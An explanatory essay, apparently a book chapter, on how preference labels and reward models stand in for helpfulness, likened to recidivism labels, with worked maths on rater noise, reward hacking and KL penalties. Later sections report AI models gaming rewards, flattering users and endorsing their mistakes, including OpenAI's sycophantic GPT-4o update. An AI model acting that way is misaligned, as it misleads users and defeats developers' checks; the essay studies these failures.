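P(A chosen over B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

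Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The formula gives a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−1), or 73%, that a rater will choose A. During training, the penalty for each label is −log of the probability the model gave to the recorded choice, which is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. If 73 of 100 raters choose A, the average penalty is lowest when the scores differ by log(73/27), or about 1, so training leaves the scores unchanged. If 90 choose A, training widens the gap to log(90/10), or about 2.2. The gap is therefore the share of raters who choose A, expressed as log odds. As with arrests, this share is the expected label, and the calculation does not include helpfulness.

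Only the difference between the scores matters, since adding 10 to both leaves the prediction unchanged. A label therefore can't show whether either answer is good. Lambert notes that the chosen answer is often not correct, only better than the alternative. The label also omits the rater's reasons. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, point out that a rater may weigh helpfulness, correctness, safety, politeness and clarity, while the reward model learns only which answer won. They trained ten reward models on a public set of comparisons from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. When given only the text, every model had an AUC below 0.74, not far above the 0.69 that COMPAS achieved on recorded reoffending, though the tasks are very different.

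The Bradley-Terry model also treats disagreement between people as indecision. Suppose 70 of 100 raters choose a short answer over a long one. Everyone might lean slightly towards short answers and choose one 70% of the time, or 70 people might always want short answers and 30 always want long ones. If each person makes one choice, both cases produce the same labels and the same fitted gap of 0.85. As with even and uneven policing, the training file can't show which case is true. In the second case, a chatbot that always gives the higher-scoring answer will disappoint the same 30 people every time.

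### Who or what makes the choice

According to Lambert, a human preference label costs at least a dollar, and sometimes over $10, while a label from an AI judge costs less than a cent. Developers therefore use both. NVIDIA, for example, has trained its Nemotron models on a mix of human preferences bought from the data company Scale AI and feedback from language models.

Written principles can guide an AI judge. In Anthropic's method, *Constitutional AI*, a language model receives two answers and principles from a "constitution", then picks the answer that is better and fits the principles more closely. Its choice becomes a preference label. Lambert reports that Anthropic still uses the method and has updated the constitution. OpenAI publishes a similar document, the Model Spec, and has trained reasoning models to consult written policies directly.

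A program can supply the label for some tasks. It can check whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct, or whether every sentence of a poem starts with the letter G when the user asked for that. Developers can reward the model directly for passing the test, or pair an answer that passes with one that fails and label the first one "chosen".

*Rubrics* extend this approach to tasks that no program can check. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) defines a rubric as a structured set of criteria for a particular prompt. Lambert reprints one for a museum curator who wants five mysterious artifacts for an exhibition. It requires exactly five artifacts, each from a different culture and period, and lists engaging language as a criterion. An AI judge checks the answer against each criterion, and a formula combines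 the results.

One training signal can draw on several of these sources. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trains a model to write rubrics for judging research reports. A rubric earns reward if it ranks the report that people preferred above the one they rejected, and if an AI judge considers it well made. It loses a point if it fails an automatic format check. Only the reward for ranking comes directly from human comparisons.

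Companies rarely reveal what share of their preference labels comes from humans and what share from AI. Lambert writes that the balance in the latest models is unknown, and that no open model has been released with all its human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. It is harder for an outsider to find out what a commercial chatbot's labels record than what a recidivism label records, because states publish their definitions of recidivism.

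As a rule of thumb, Lambert describes human labels as high in noise and low in bias, and AI labels as the reverse. The comparison is useful but understates the label bias in human labels, because Lambert also lists ways people systematically favor certain answers, such as longer ones, ones with particular formatting or openings, and ones that agree with the user. If an AI judge gives more consistent verdicts than people do, its labels are more reliable, but that consistency doesn't make them more valid.

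### The parts of the definition

A preference label combines several decisions, and most of them have a counterpart in a definition of recidivism.

| Part | Recidivism | Preference label |
|---|---|---|
| Intended concept | Reoffending | Helpfulness or harmlessness |
| Cases that receive a label | People who were free to reoffend | Answers that somebody saw |
| Marker event or type of feedback | Arrest, conviction or return to prison | Click, rating or comparison |
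| Whose decision it records | Police officer, prosecutor, judge or parole officer | User, paid rater or AI judge |
| Time | Follow-up window, often two or three years | Moment of judgment, usually just after reading |
| Detection | Chance that an offence leads to an arrest | Chance that the rater notices an error |

The type of feedback corresponds to the marker event in recidivism data. A user may click a thumbs-up button, score an answer from one to five or choose between two answers. Developers often convert all of these into the same yes-or-no label. Anthropic's early raters used an eight-point scale to mark how strongly they preferred one answer to another, but Anthropic trained its reward model only on which answer they preferred. Slight and strong preferences therefore received the same label, just as a misdemeanour and a robbery do in most recidivism data.

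The type of feedback can also change which answer ranks higher. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the machine learning conference ICML, cites experiments from 1971 in which people chose one option over another but gave the rejected option a higher numerical rating. Neither the choice nor the rating is more official, so developers have to decide which better represents what they want to know.

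The label also depends on who makes the judgment. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of the same 150 chatbot prompts from 0 to 100. People with more experience of online abuse tended to give higher ratings, while men, liberals and people with more education tended to give lower ones. Raters' traits explained only about 2% of the variation, compared with 27% for features of the prompts. Even so, a company that hires raters from a narrow group can shift its labels in one direction.

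The follow-up window for a preference label is very short because it ends when the person judges the response. Suppose a chatbot writes a spreadsheet formula that leaves out the last row. The user clicks thumbs-up and discovers the mistake a week later, when the totals don't match, but the label still records a success. A paid rater who compares two such formulas may never use either one. Developers can watch for later signs of trouble, such as a user repeating the question or closing the page, but people also close a page when they have what they need.

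Errors that raters miss are the counterpart of crimes that don't lead to arrest. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that a rater may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. Suppose raters compare a correct but hesitant answer with a confident wrong one. Those who notice the error always choose the correct answer, while 70% of those who miss it choose the confident one. If s is the chance of noticing, then:

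P(correct answer chosen) = s + 0.3 × (1 − s)

On an easy subject where raters notice 80% of errors, they choose the correct answer 86% of the time. On a hard subject where they notice 20%, they choose it 44% of the time, and the reward model learns to score the wrong answer higher. This reversal happens once raters notice fewer than about 29% of errors. A missed error can do more damage than a missed burglary, because the label may then favour the wrong answer.

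### Asking about facts and asking about rules

The wording of the question is also part of the operationalization. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested the effect of wording with four invented codes: a dress code, a school meal policy, rules about dogs in an apartment building and guidelines for online comments. Each code prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. The researchers collected labels on 2,000 images or comments for each code.

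Twenty people reported which of the three features each item had, without seeing the code. If a person reported any of them, the researchers counted that as a judgment that the item broke the code. Another 20 people read the code and said whether the item broke it.

Logically, the two procedures should give the same result, but people found fewer violations when they judged the rule directly. On average, the gap was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. The difference was statistically significant for 38% of the individual meal images. Some of the gap could come from combining three answers, since three chances to say yes by mistake will produce more violations than one. But people also reported 11 of the 12 individual features more often when the question was only about features. Telling them what the judgment was for, such as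 deciding whether clothes suited an office, did not remove the gap.

The difference carried over when Balagopalan and colleagues trained models on each set of labels and tested them against people's direct judgments of whether the rule was broken. In all four settings, the models trained on feature labels were less accurate and wrongly reported violations more often. Their accuracy fell by about as much as it would from adding 20% to 40% random noise to the training labels. Unlike random noise, the feature labels tended to push errors towards harsher verdicts.

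The researchers suggest that people give others the benefit of the doubt when they judge a violation, because a false accusation does harm that a wrong description usually doesn't. Direct judgments of violations still aren't correct for every purpose. A landlord who wants to count large dogs should ask about size. But a company that wants to know whether people think a comment breaks its rules can't safely infer this from a list of the comment's features.

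Rubrics similarly split a judgment into parts. Balagopalan and colleagues studied people recruited online, so their results may not apply to AI judges. The results are still a reason for developers to check whether a score built from separate criteria matches the verdict people would give on the whole answer.

### What raters believe about the model

A rater who knows that a choice will train a system may consider what the system would do after learning from it. For example, a self-driving car might have a short route along a cliff and a longer one inland. A rater who believes the car is skilful may prefer the cliff route, but if the car is clumsy, learning from that choice could lead it to drive off the cliff.

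*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such beliefs affect people's choices. One group watched a video of a simulated car driving well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. In each pair, the car drove legally in both clips, but faster in one and more cautiously in the other.

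People who had seen the crash leaned more towards cautious driving than people who had seen the car drive well (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the group that saw no video. The analysis covered only 138 of the 259 participants, and only the choices they made with extreme confidence. Still, both groups judged clips from the same set, so their labels recorded something about their expectations as well as the driving.

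Dandekar and colleagues also simulated what happens when a rater is wrong about how reliably an agent moves. The agent had to cross a small grid without falling off a cliff. When it always moved as intended, it earned an average of 7.9 points if the simulated rater knew this, but 3.5 if the rater assumed that half of its moves would be random. When half of its moves were random, it earned −7.4 if the rater knew this and −8.5 if the rater assumed perfect control.

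None of this involved language models. If the effect extends to them, a rater who trusts a chatbot's medical knowledge might prefer a firm diagnosis, while one who doesn't might prefer advice to see a doctor. The researchers recommend showing raters typical examples of what the current model can do before they choose.

### Preferences that may not exist

The parallel with recidivism fails because the preference a label is meant to record may not exist beforehand. A burglary happens whether or not anyone records it, but a person who has never considered whether a chatbot should give opinions about celebrities may have no preference until they are asked for one on a rating screen. In that case there is no true value Y to compare with the label Y′, so the label's error, Y′ − Y, is undefined.

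The parallel still holds when the designers want to know a fact, such as whether a program runs or a date is correct. It also holds for choices between a clearly good answer and a clearly bad one, where Ghafouri and colleagues accept that most people have stable preferences. They are concerned instead with questions about values, harm and politics, which matter a great deal to companies that want their models to behave well.

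In 1964, Philip Converse found that people who answered the same political question months apart often gave essentially unrelated answers. Researchers call an answer from someone who has no opinion a *non-attitude*. Other researchers found that people often *construct* a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. For instance, they choose differently when told that a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when told that it has a 10% mortality rate.

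Even a stable preference may not match the designers' concept. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical. Each could give the same answer every time, so asking them again would not reveal that they interpret the word differently.

The damage non-attitudes do depends on how people choose when they have no view. Suppose 40 of 100 raters have a settled preference, and 32 of them favour answer A over answer B. If the other 60 choose at random, they add only label noise, and A still wins with about 62 votes. If they all follow a superficial cue, such as picking the longer answer, and that is B, they add label bias, and A receives only 32 votes.

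### Rating the same thing twice

Ghafouri and colleagues measured how often people contradict themselves in the PluriHarms ratings and in PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbots' responses. They compared the scores each person gave to pairs of similar items, and called a pair inconsistent if its scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In PRISM, 20% of 683 pairs were inconsistent, and in PluriHarms, 36% of 673 pairs were.

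These rates overstate the problem. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM involved identical responses to identical prompts, so in the rest the rater may have had a reason to prefer one response. In PluriHarms, more than half of the 673 pairs consisted of prompts that the researchers thought deserved different ratings. By the definitions in their appendix, the rater had correctly given the worse prompt a clearly higher score in about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" pairs.

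A narrower sample avoids this difficulty. In 44 of the PRISM pairs, the same person had twice scored the same response from the same model to the same prompt. The two scores differed by 15 to 90 points, averaging 35. The researchers read each case and judged which explanation was most likely.

| Explanation | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the greeting "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 |
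| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact, such as a misread response | 4 | A reply that merely repeated the user's words scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person scored 63 and 85 |

It is hard to imagine a preference about the greeting that would explain scores of 10, 50 and 100. But the 44 cases cannot show how common such contradictions are, because the researchers selected them for having different scores. The classification also depends on interpretation. The researchers classified all 18 inconsistencies about greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, but generic content was one of their reasons for using that label.

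PluriHarms contains no exact repeats, so the comparison used pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words. Across three pairs, 17% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 and a reworded version 0. The average rating also fell, from 80 for the first wording to 65 for the second. If the prompts are equivalent, that drop is label bias due to wording, and averaging over more raters would not remove it. However, a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and some people might reasonably think a request to ignore alarms sounds worse. A follow-up survey found similar effects, but it had only 15 participants.

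### How many verdicts change

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent raters reverses the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. To measure inconsistency, they grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated for each rater:

inconsistency = variance of ratings within a theme / expected variance in a random set of the rater's ratings of the same size

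A value near 1 means the person's ratings vary as much within a theme as across the whole dataset. The researchers divided raters at the median, and the more consistent half gave ratings about 13 points higher on average, so removing the other half makes the verdicts stricter. They repeatedly drew panels of five raters and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50.

According to the paper's appendix, 17 of the 150 verdicts (11%) changed when the panels came only from the consistent half, and 11 changed when they came only from the inconsistent half. The published 18.6% seems to be the sum of the two, 28 out of 150, although only the 17 changes came from removing inconsistent raters.

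The ratio may also fail to measure inconsistency. Three prompts about drugs might range from a question about side effects to a request for help making drugs. One rater might score them 5, 50 and 95, and another might score them all 90. If the two raters' scores vary equally across the whole dataset, the second counts as more consistent, although the first has paid more attention to how the prompts differ. PluriHarms deliberately includes prompts at every level of harm, so this could affect many raters. It might also explain part of the 13-point difference, since someone who rates everything on an alarming theme near the top of the scale will have both a low ratio and a high average.

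The 17 changed verdicts also need to be compared with a baseline, as do differences between models trained on different recidivism labels. Using only a randomly chosen half of the raters would change some verdicts too, especially in a dataset whose designers aimed to draw 64% of its prompts from the middle of the harm scale. The simulation shows that the choice of raters can change borderline verdicts, but not that the consistent raters' verdicts are better or that a similar share would change in ordinary training data.

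### Objections to the non-attitude argument

Some researchers would reply that statistical models can already deal with unreliable raters, by extending the Bradley-Terry model with a number for each rater's reliability or each item's difficulty. Ghafouri and colleagues answer that non-attitudes, constructed preferences and misread answers need different remedies, and that the inconsistent raters in their data leaned towards leniency instead of scattering evenly. The leniency alone doesn't defeat the objection, since a richer model can include a term for it. Their point about remedies is stronger, because if each person judges each pair only once, no one can tell from the data whether a choice reflects a settled view, and no noise model can supply the missing evidence.

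Asking raters some questions twice would identify those who answer almost at random, but not those who consistently apply a different idea of helpfulness. In a job with 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each, repeating 5% of the items would add $250 to a bill of $5,000.

Inattention is a simpler explanation for many of the contradictions. A bored rater could easily score the same greeting at 10 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues respond that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and depend on the wording and content of the item. Both explanations are probably true of some raters. Training on random answers affects a reward model in the same way whether the rater was bored or had no opinion, but the remedies differ. Shorter sessions may help bored raters, and raters with no opinion need an "unsure" button.

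The most important uncertainty is whether any of this changes the models that companies train. Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a reward model on filtered labels, and they leave open whether doing so would improve one. Balagopalan and colleagues showed that changing the question can alter a trained model, but only in small classifiers of images and comments.

Human ratings may also matter less as companies rely more on automatic tests and AI judges. Automatic tests avoid the problem of raters having no preference when there is a fact to check. AI judges only partly avoid it, because developers often validate them by how well they agree with people. If those people had no preference, agreement with them is not evidence that the judge can recognize a helpful answer.

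## What happens when a model is trained to earn the label

A recidivism score does not change the people it describes. If police rarely catch burglars in one part of a city, the model underestimates their risk, but nobody then trains the burglars to get even lower scores. Developers do repeatedly change a language model so that the reward model scores its answers higher, and its answers may end up unlike any that raters compared.

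Training a model to earn the label gives rare errors much more influence. Suppose a reward model overrates one answer in every 1,000. In a random sample of answers, those errors would barely change the average score. But training favours whatever scores highest, so with enough training, overrated answers may make up most of what the model writes.

Researchers call this *reward hacking*. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) uses the definition from Laidlaw and colleagues, whose traffic program learned to block the on-ramps. Under this definition, reward hacking occurs when a proxy correlates with the true reward on the original model's behaviour, but a model optimized for the proxy earns less of the true reward than the original did. A reward model can therefore pass a test on the answers a language model writes before training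 and still fail on the answers it writes afterwards.

### An example with two features

Suppose a user writes that antibiotics will cure their cold and asks which one to take. Raters have tended to choose answers that endorse the user's view, so the reward model has learned to score two features, each from 0 to 10:

reward = a × quality + (1 − a) × agreement with the user

Let a be 0.6. The language model writes four kinds of answer.

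| Answer | Share of the model's answers | Quality | Agreement | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muddled advice | 50% | 5 | 3 | 4.2 |
| Plain correction | 44.99% | 8 | 1 | 5.2 |
| Warm endorsement of the mistake | 5% | 3 | 10 | 5.8 |
| Excellent, tactful correction | 0.01% | 10 | 3 | 7.2 |

A simple way to use the scores is *best-of-N*, in which the model writes N answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. A larger N means stronger selection.

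| N | Most frequent winner | How often it wins | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Muddled advice | 50% | 6.3 |
| 4 | Plain correction | 75% | 6.9 |
| 16 | Warm endorsement | 56% | 5.2 |
| 100 | Warm endorsement | 98% | 3.1 |
| 10,000 | Excellent correction | 63% | 7.4 |

Mild selection improves the answers because it removes the muddled ones. Stronger selection makes them worse, even though quality has more weight than agreement and the highest-scoring answer corrects the user. This happens because the model endorses the mistake once in 20 answers but writes an excellent correction only once in 10,000, so a set of 100 answers nearly always contains an endorsement and almost never contains an excellent correction. If endorsements were as rare as excellent corrections, with plain corrections in their place, average quality would never fall below its starting level.

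The outcome is also sensitive to the weights. When a is above about 0.64, the plain correction outscores the endorsement. At N = 100, lowering a from 0.65 to 0.60 cuts average quality from 8.0 to 3.1.

Models trained with reinforcement learning also tend to learn the easiest rewarded feature first. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, describes a model that earns points for solving a mathematics problem and for putting its answer in a box. If the problems are still too hard for it, the model learns to give confident, neatly boxed answers that are wrong.

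### The penalty for drifting

Developers usually limit how far training can move a model. They subtract a penalty from the reward, equal to a number λ times the *KL divergence*, which measures how much the probabilities of the model's answers have changed. The best possible compromise between reward and penalty has an exact form:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(reward / λ)

A smaller λ lets the model drift further. If one answer outscores another by 0.5, training multiplies its frequency relative to the other by 1.6 when λ is 1 and by 148 when λ is 0.1.

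*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example of how a reward that looks accurate can lower quality. A model has three possible answers, and the reward for each is 0.6 times its true acceptability plus 0.4 times a spurious feature.

| Answer | Original share | True acceptability | Spurious feature | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
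| 2 | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The reward has a correlation of 0.88 with acceptability on the original model's answers, so a developer who checked this would probably be satisfied. Gans notes that average acceptability falls from 0.743 towards 0.4 as λ approaches zero, because the model ends up giving only answer 3. Applying the formula at intermediate values of λ shows that the average rises before it falls.

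| λ | Average reward | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.05 | 0.613 | 0.857 |
| 0.01 | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| Near zero | 0.640 | 0.400 |

The reward rises at every step, so a developer who watched only the reward would not know when to stop.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) derives an exact expression for the harm caused by training on a faulty reward. The main idea follows from the formula above. If the reward is the true reward plus an error ε, then e^(reward/λ) splits into e^(true reward/λ) × e^(ε/λ). Compared with training on the true reward, training on the faulty one multiplies each answer's relative frequency by e^(ε/λ). An error that is the same for every answer cancels out, just as a constant error in a risk score leaves the ranking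 unchanged. If an error favours some answers, its effect grows exponentially as the error gets larger or λ gets smaller.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues say the resulting loss of true reward also grows exponentially. If quality has a minimum, the loss can grow this way only up to a point. In Gans's example, it cannot exceed 0.5, the difference between the best and worst answers.

The paper also proves that if the errors of several reward models are independent, averaging more models shrinks the error. Averaging does not remove errors that all the models share, such as label bias. If every model learned from raters who liked agreement, the average will also reward it. These results are mathematical, and the paper's experiments measured how much reward each training method gained, not how much quality it lost.

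Liu and colleagues prove a guarantee that makes the role of drift explicit. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward on the original model's behaviour, G the gain in the proxy and D a measure of drift related to the KL divergence. With both rewards scaled to have a standard deviation of 1:

true improvement ≥ r × G − √(1 − r²) × √(D − G²)

If the correlation is perfect, the subtracted term is zero. Otherwise it grows with drift, and eventually the guarantee no longer rules out a decline. For Gans's three answers, the formula guarantees an improvement when λ is 0.05 but not when it is 0.005.

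### Whether quality has to fall

In the standard experiment on this question, Gao and colleagues used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters, trained "proxy" reward models on its choices, and then optimized against the proxies. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that the gap between proxy and gold scores grew predictably with the strength of optimization. According to the survey, later researchers found a similar decline with methods that train directly on preference labels without a separate reward model. Retraining the reward model on fresh feedback slowed the decline, but each round helped less.

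*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) repeats the design with newer models. Its gold model has 70 billion parameters, its proxies have between 0.6 and 4 billion, and the number of comparisons ranges from 600 to 300,000. The design lets researchers measure the "true" quality of any answer without new human ratings. But the gold model is itself a reward model, so the experiments show how far one model departs from another and cannot detect errors that the gold model shares with the human raters it learned from.

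Too much training on a flawed score does not always make quality drop, although the survey concludes that it eventually will. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a score that is always too high by the same amount still ranks answers perfectly, so selecting on it does no harm. It also cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which quality can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. In the antibiotics example, quality rose, fell and then recovered because the highest-scoring answer happened to be a good one.

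The same paper describes a case in which nobody retrained a model. Wahi (2026) reported that one change to a prompt raised a score for the model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The explanations began to imitate the wording that the score rewarded, but the model's precision at identifying defects did not improve. Selecting among prompts can exploit a proxy in the same way as selecting among answers.

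### Agreement with the user

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to endorse what a user believes even when it is false. The best-known early study is by Sharma and colleagues. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports their findings that people in Anthropic's comparison data were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, and that optimizing for a model of those preferences sometimes sacrificed truth for agreement. In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues showed a related problem. Preference training did not make the model better at the tasks, but people with only a few minutes per answer approved more of its wrong answers.

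These studies did not fully explain when training makes sycophancy worse. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give a condition. With mild training, the share of answers that endorse a mistake rises if the reward model gives those answers a higher average score than answers that correct it. If all the endorsements receive one score and all the corrections another, the formula for training gives a simple rule:

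new odds of endorsing = old odds × e^(score gap / λ)

Shapira and colleagues note that the effect nearly vanishes if the original model is confident enough in the correct answer that it almost never endorses the mistake. But this protection can fail when λ is small. With a score gap of 0.5, training raises a 1% rate of endorsing the mistake to only 1.6% if λ = 1, but to 60% if λ = 0.1.

They also trace the gap back to the raters. In their model, the reward favours agreement if the average *log odds* that raters choose it over a correction are positive. That average can be negative even when raters choose agreement more often overall. Suppose raters choose agreement 57% of the time in nine pairs of answers, but only 5% of the time in a tenth, where the mistake is dangerous. They choose agreement 52% of the time overall. But the strong preference for correction in the tenth pair outweighs the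 slight preferences for agreement in the other nine, so the average log odds are slightly negative and the reward favours correction.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement with a user's mistake. They took factual questions and either added a hint that the user believed a wrong answer or had the user challenge the model's reply. For each question, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with the reward models. The endorsements had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. The rate was slightly higher when the user challenged the reply.

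They then applied best-of-N selection to another model's answers. On questions where endorsement scored higher, a larger N led to more sycophancy, as the theory predicts. The researchers had generated the 128 scored answers by instructing a model to agree or disagree, so the 30% to 40% may not match the rate for answers a chatbot would write unprompted. The best-of-N test is more convincing because the selected answers came from a model with no such instruction.

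Their proposed remedy subtracts a penalty from the reward when an answer endorses a false belief. The penalty is just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising. They prove that this changes the trained model as little as possible, but they did not train a model with it. The remedy also requires a developer to know which beliefs are false and to reliably detect when an answer agrees with them, which amounts to having a second measure.

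### Training on users' reactions

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer. A mistaken user judges the answer with the same mistaken belief, which an independent rater may not share. Chatbot companies collect labels from the prompt's own writer whenever a user clicks a reaction button.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) trained models to earn "love" reactions. The models asked about half as many follow-up questions at the end of their answers and said "bye!" more often. The most strongly optimized version sometimes said goodbye after every message, even when the user had typed only "ok". Users tended to give love reactions at the end of a conversation, so goodbyes and love reactions appeared together in the data. The reward model learned this association, but saying goodbye early does not make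 a conversation better.

The most prominent case is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI describes in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that this behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

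The update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial when tested alone. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the clicks probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. In the two-feature example, adding such a signal lowers a, and even a small reduction can change which answer scores higher.

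OpenAI's checks before the release failed for a reason familiar from recidivism audits. The model did well on standard evaluations, but none of those that could block a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an *A/B test*, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing the results. Such tests measure, among other things, thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Because the same kind of clicks had helped train the model, it would tend to do well on a test that counts them.

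OpenAI did have a second measure, the judgement of expert testers, some of whom said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company released the update anyway because users who tried it seemed to like it, and later called this the wrong decision. It has since promised to let such concerns block a release even when the metrics are good. In its first statement, quoted on its forum in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. A click records only how an answer seems at the time, so it misses later problems such as the spreadsheet formula that fails after a week.

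OpenAI's account is good evidence of how it tested the model, but weaker evidence of what caused the sycophancy. The company called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish results from training the same model without the click data. It also said ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations may have made the problem worse in some cases.

### Whether automatic tests remove the problem

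One reply is that developers should stop training models on what people say they like. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers train models by comparing mathematical answers with known solutions and by running code against tests. A model can't score higher on these checks by flattering someone's beliefs. For some tasks, the reply is nearly right. If a proof checker accepts a proof, the proof is correct, and the main remaining risk is that the formal statement differs from what the mathematician meant.

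Software tests check only the behaviour that somebody thought to test. "Passes the tests" stands in for "solves the problem", much as "arrested within two years" stands in for "reoffended". *SWE-bench Verified*, a widely used benchmark, contains 500 real problems from open-source projects, and a model succeeds if its code passes hidden tests. *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), a study by the evaluation group METR, compared passing the tests with the judgment of people who maintain the projects.

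Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes and 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. They approved only 68% of the human-written changes, so METR expressed its results as a percentage of that figure, and an approval rate of 34% counted as 50%. After this adjustment, the models' success rate was about 24 percentage points lower by the maintainers' judgment than by the tests. The maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests.

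How much of this is substitution depends on what the designers meant. Maintainers rejected some changes because the code was badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Those rejections matter if the designers want code that a project can use, but not if they only want the problem fixed. Other changes broke something else or did not solve the problem, but the tests missed this.

The comparison has limits. The models had a single attempt, while human developers usually revise their code after feedback. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, and current models may do better.

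The study also offers a weak test of whether the gap grows as models improve. Between mid-2024 and late 2025, the success rate as judged by maintainers rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the success rate on the tests (standard error 5.5). We would expect this if developers were increasingly optimizing for tests. But when only models that were the best available at release were counted, the difference was 4.1 points (standard error 12.1), and in one of the three projects it went the other way. METR treats the trend as suggestive, though the gap itself appeared in all three projects.

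Tests can also reject good code. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* examined SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark on which the best models' success rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A review by AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of its 731 tasks to be broken, and a separate review by software engineers judged 249 to be broken. Some tests required details missing from the instructions, so they failed correct solutions. Others checked too little and passed incomplete ones. The engineers identified inadequate checking as the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. Both reviews covered only the 286 tasks that an automatic filter had flagged, so they could not find faults in the rest.

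Both kinds of error matter more if developers use such tests as a reward. A test that checks too little rewards a model for finding shortcuts, while one that requires an unstated detail gives no reward for a correct solution unless the model happens to guess that detail.

Maintainers' decisions are not a perfect measure either. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of how AI agents fix performance problems in software, cites research on 1,210 accepted bug fixes which found that acceptance is a poor indicator of the quality of the code that follows. It also cites a study of 659,501 proposed changes in which a contributor's history and social ties with a project raised the chance of acceptance more than including tests did.

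*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) analysed 9,799 AI-written changes that people had reviewed, and warns that acceptance depends on a project's working practices as well as on the AI's ability. METR's maintainers did not know who had written the code, which should have reduced the influence of reputation. Ordinary acceptance decisions lack that protection, and a model trained on them might learn to write changes that busy maintainers approve even when the code is poor.

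### When preference training improves quality

Preference training has often improved what its designers cared about. In 2022, OpenAI trained InstructGPT on written examples and human comparisons of outputs. The model gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. TruthfulQA is a separate measure from the preference labels, since its answers did not come from the raters who compared InstructGPT's outputs.

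Gans proves that if the reward equals an answer's true acceptability, training cannot lower average acceptability, however small the penalty for drifting. Training multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that is larger for better answers, so it can only shift probability towards them. The proof doesn't cover a reward with errors, but even a flawed reward can help, as in the three-answer example, where acceptability rose from 0.743 to 0.857 before it began to fall.

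In Shapira and colleagues' experiment, the scores did not favour endorsement on 60% to 70% of questions. On those questions, the reward models generally gave corrections a higher average score, and increasing N made the selected answers less sycophantic. The same reward models and selection method therefore improved some answers and made others worse.

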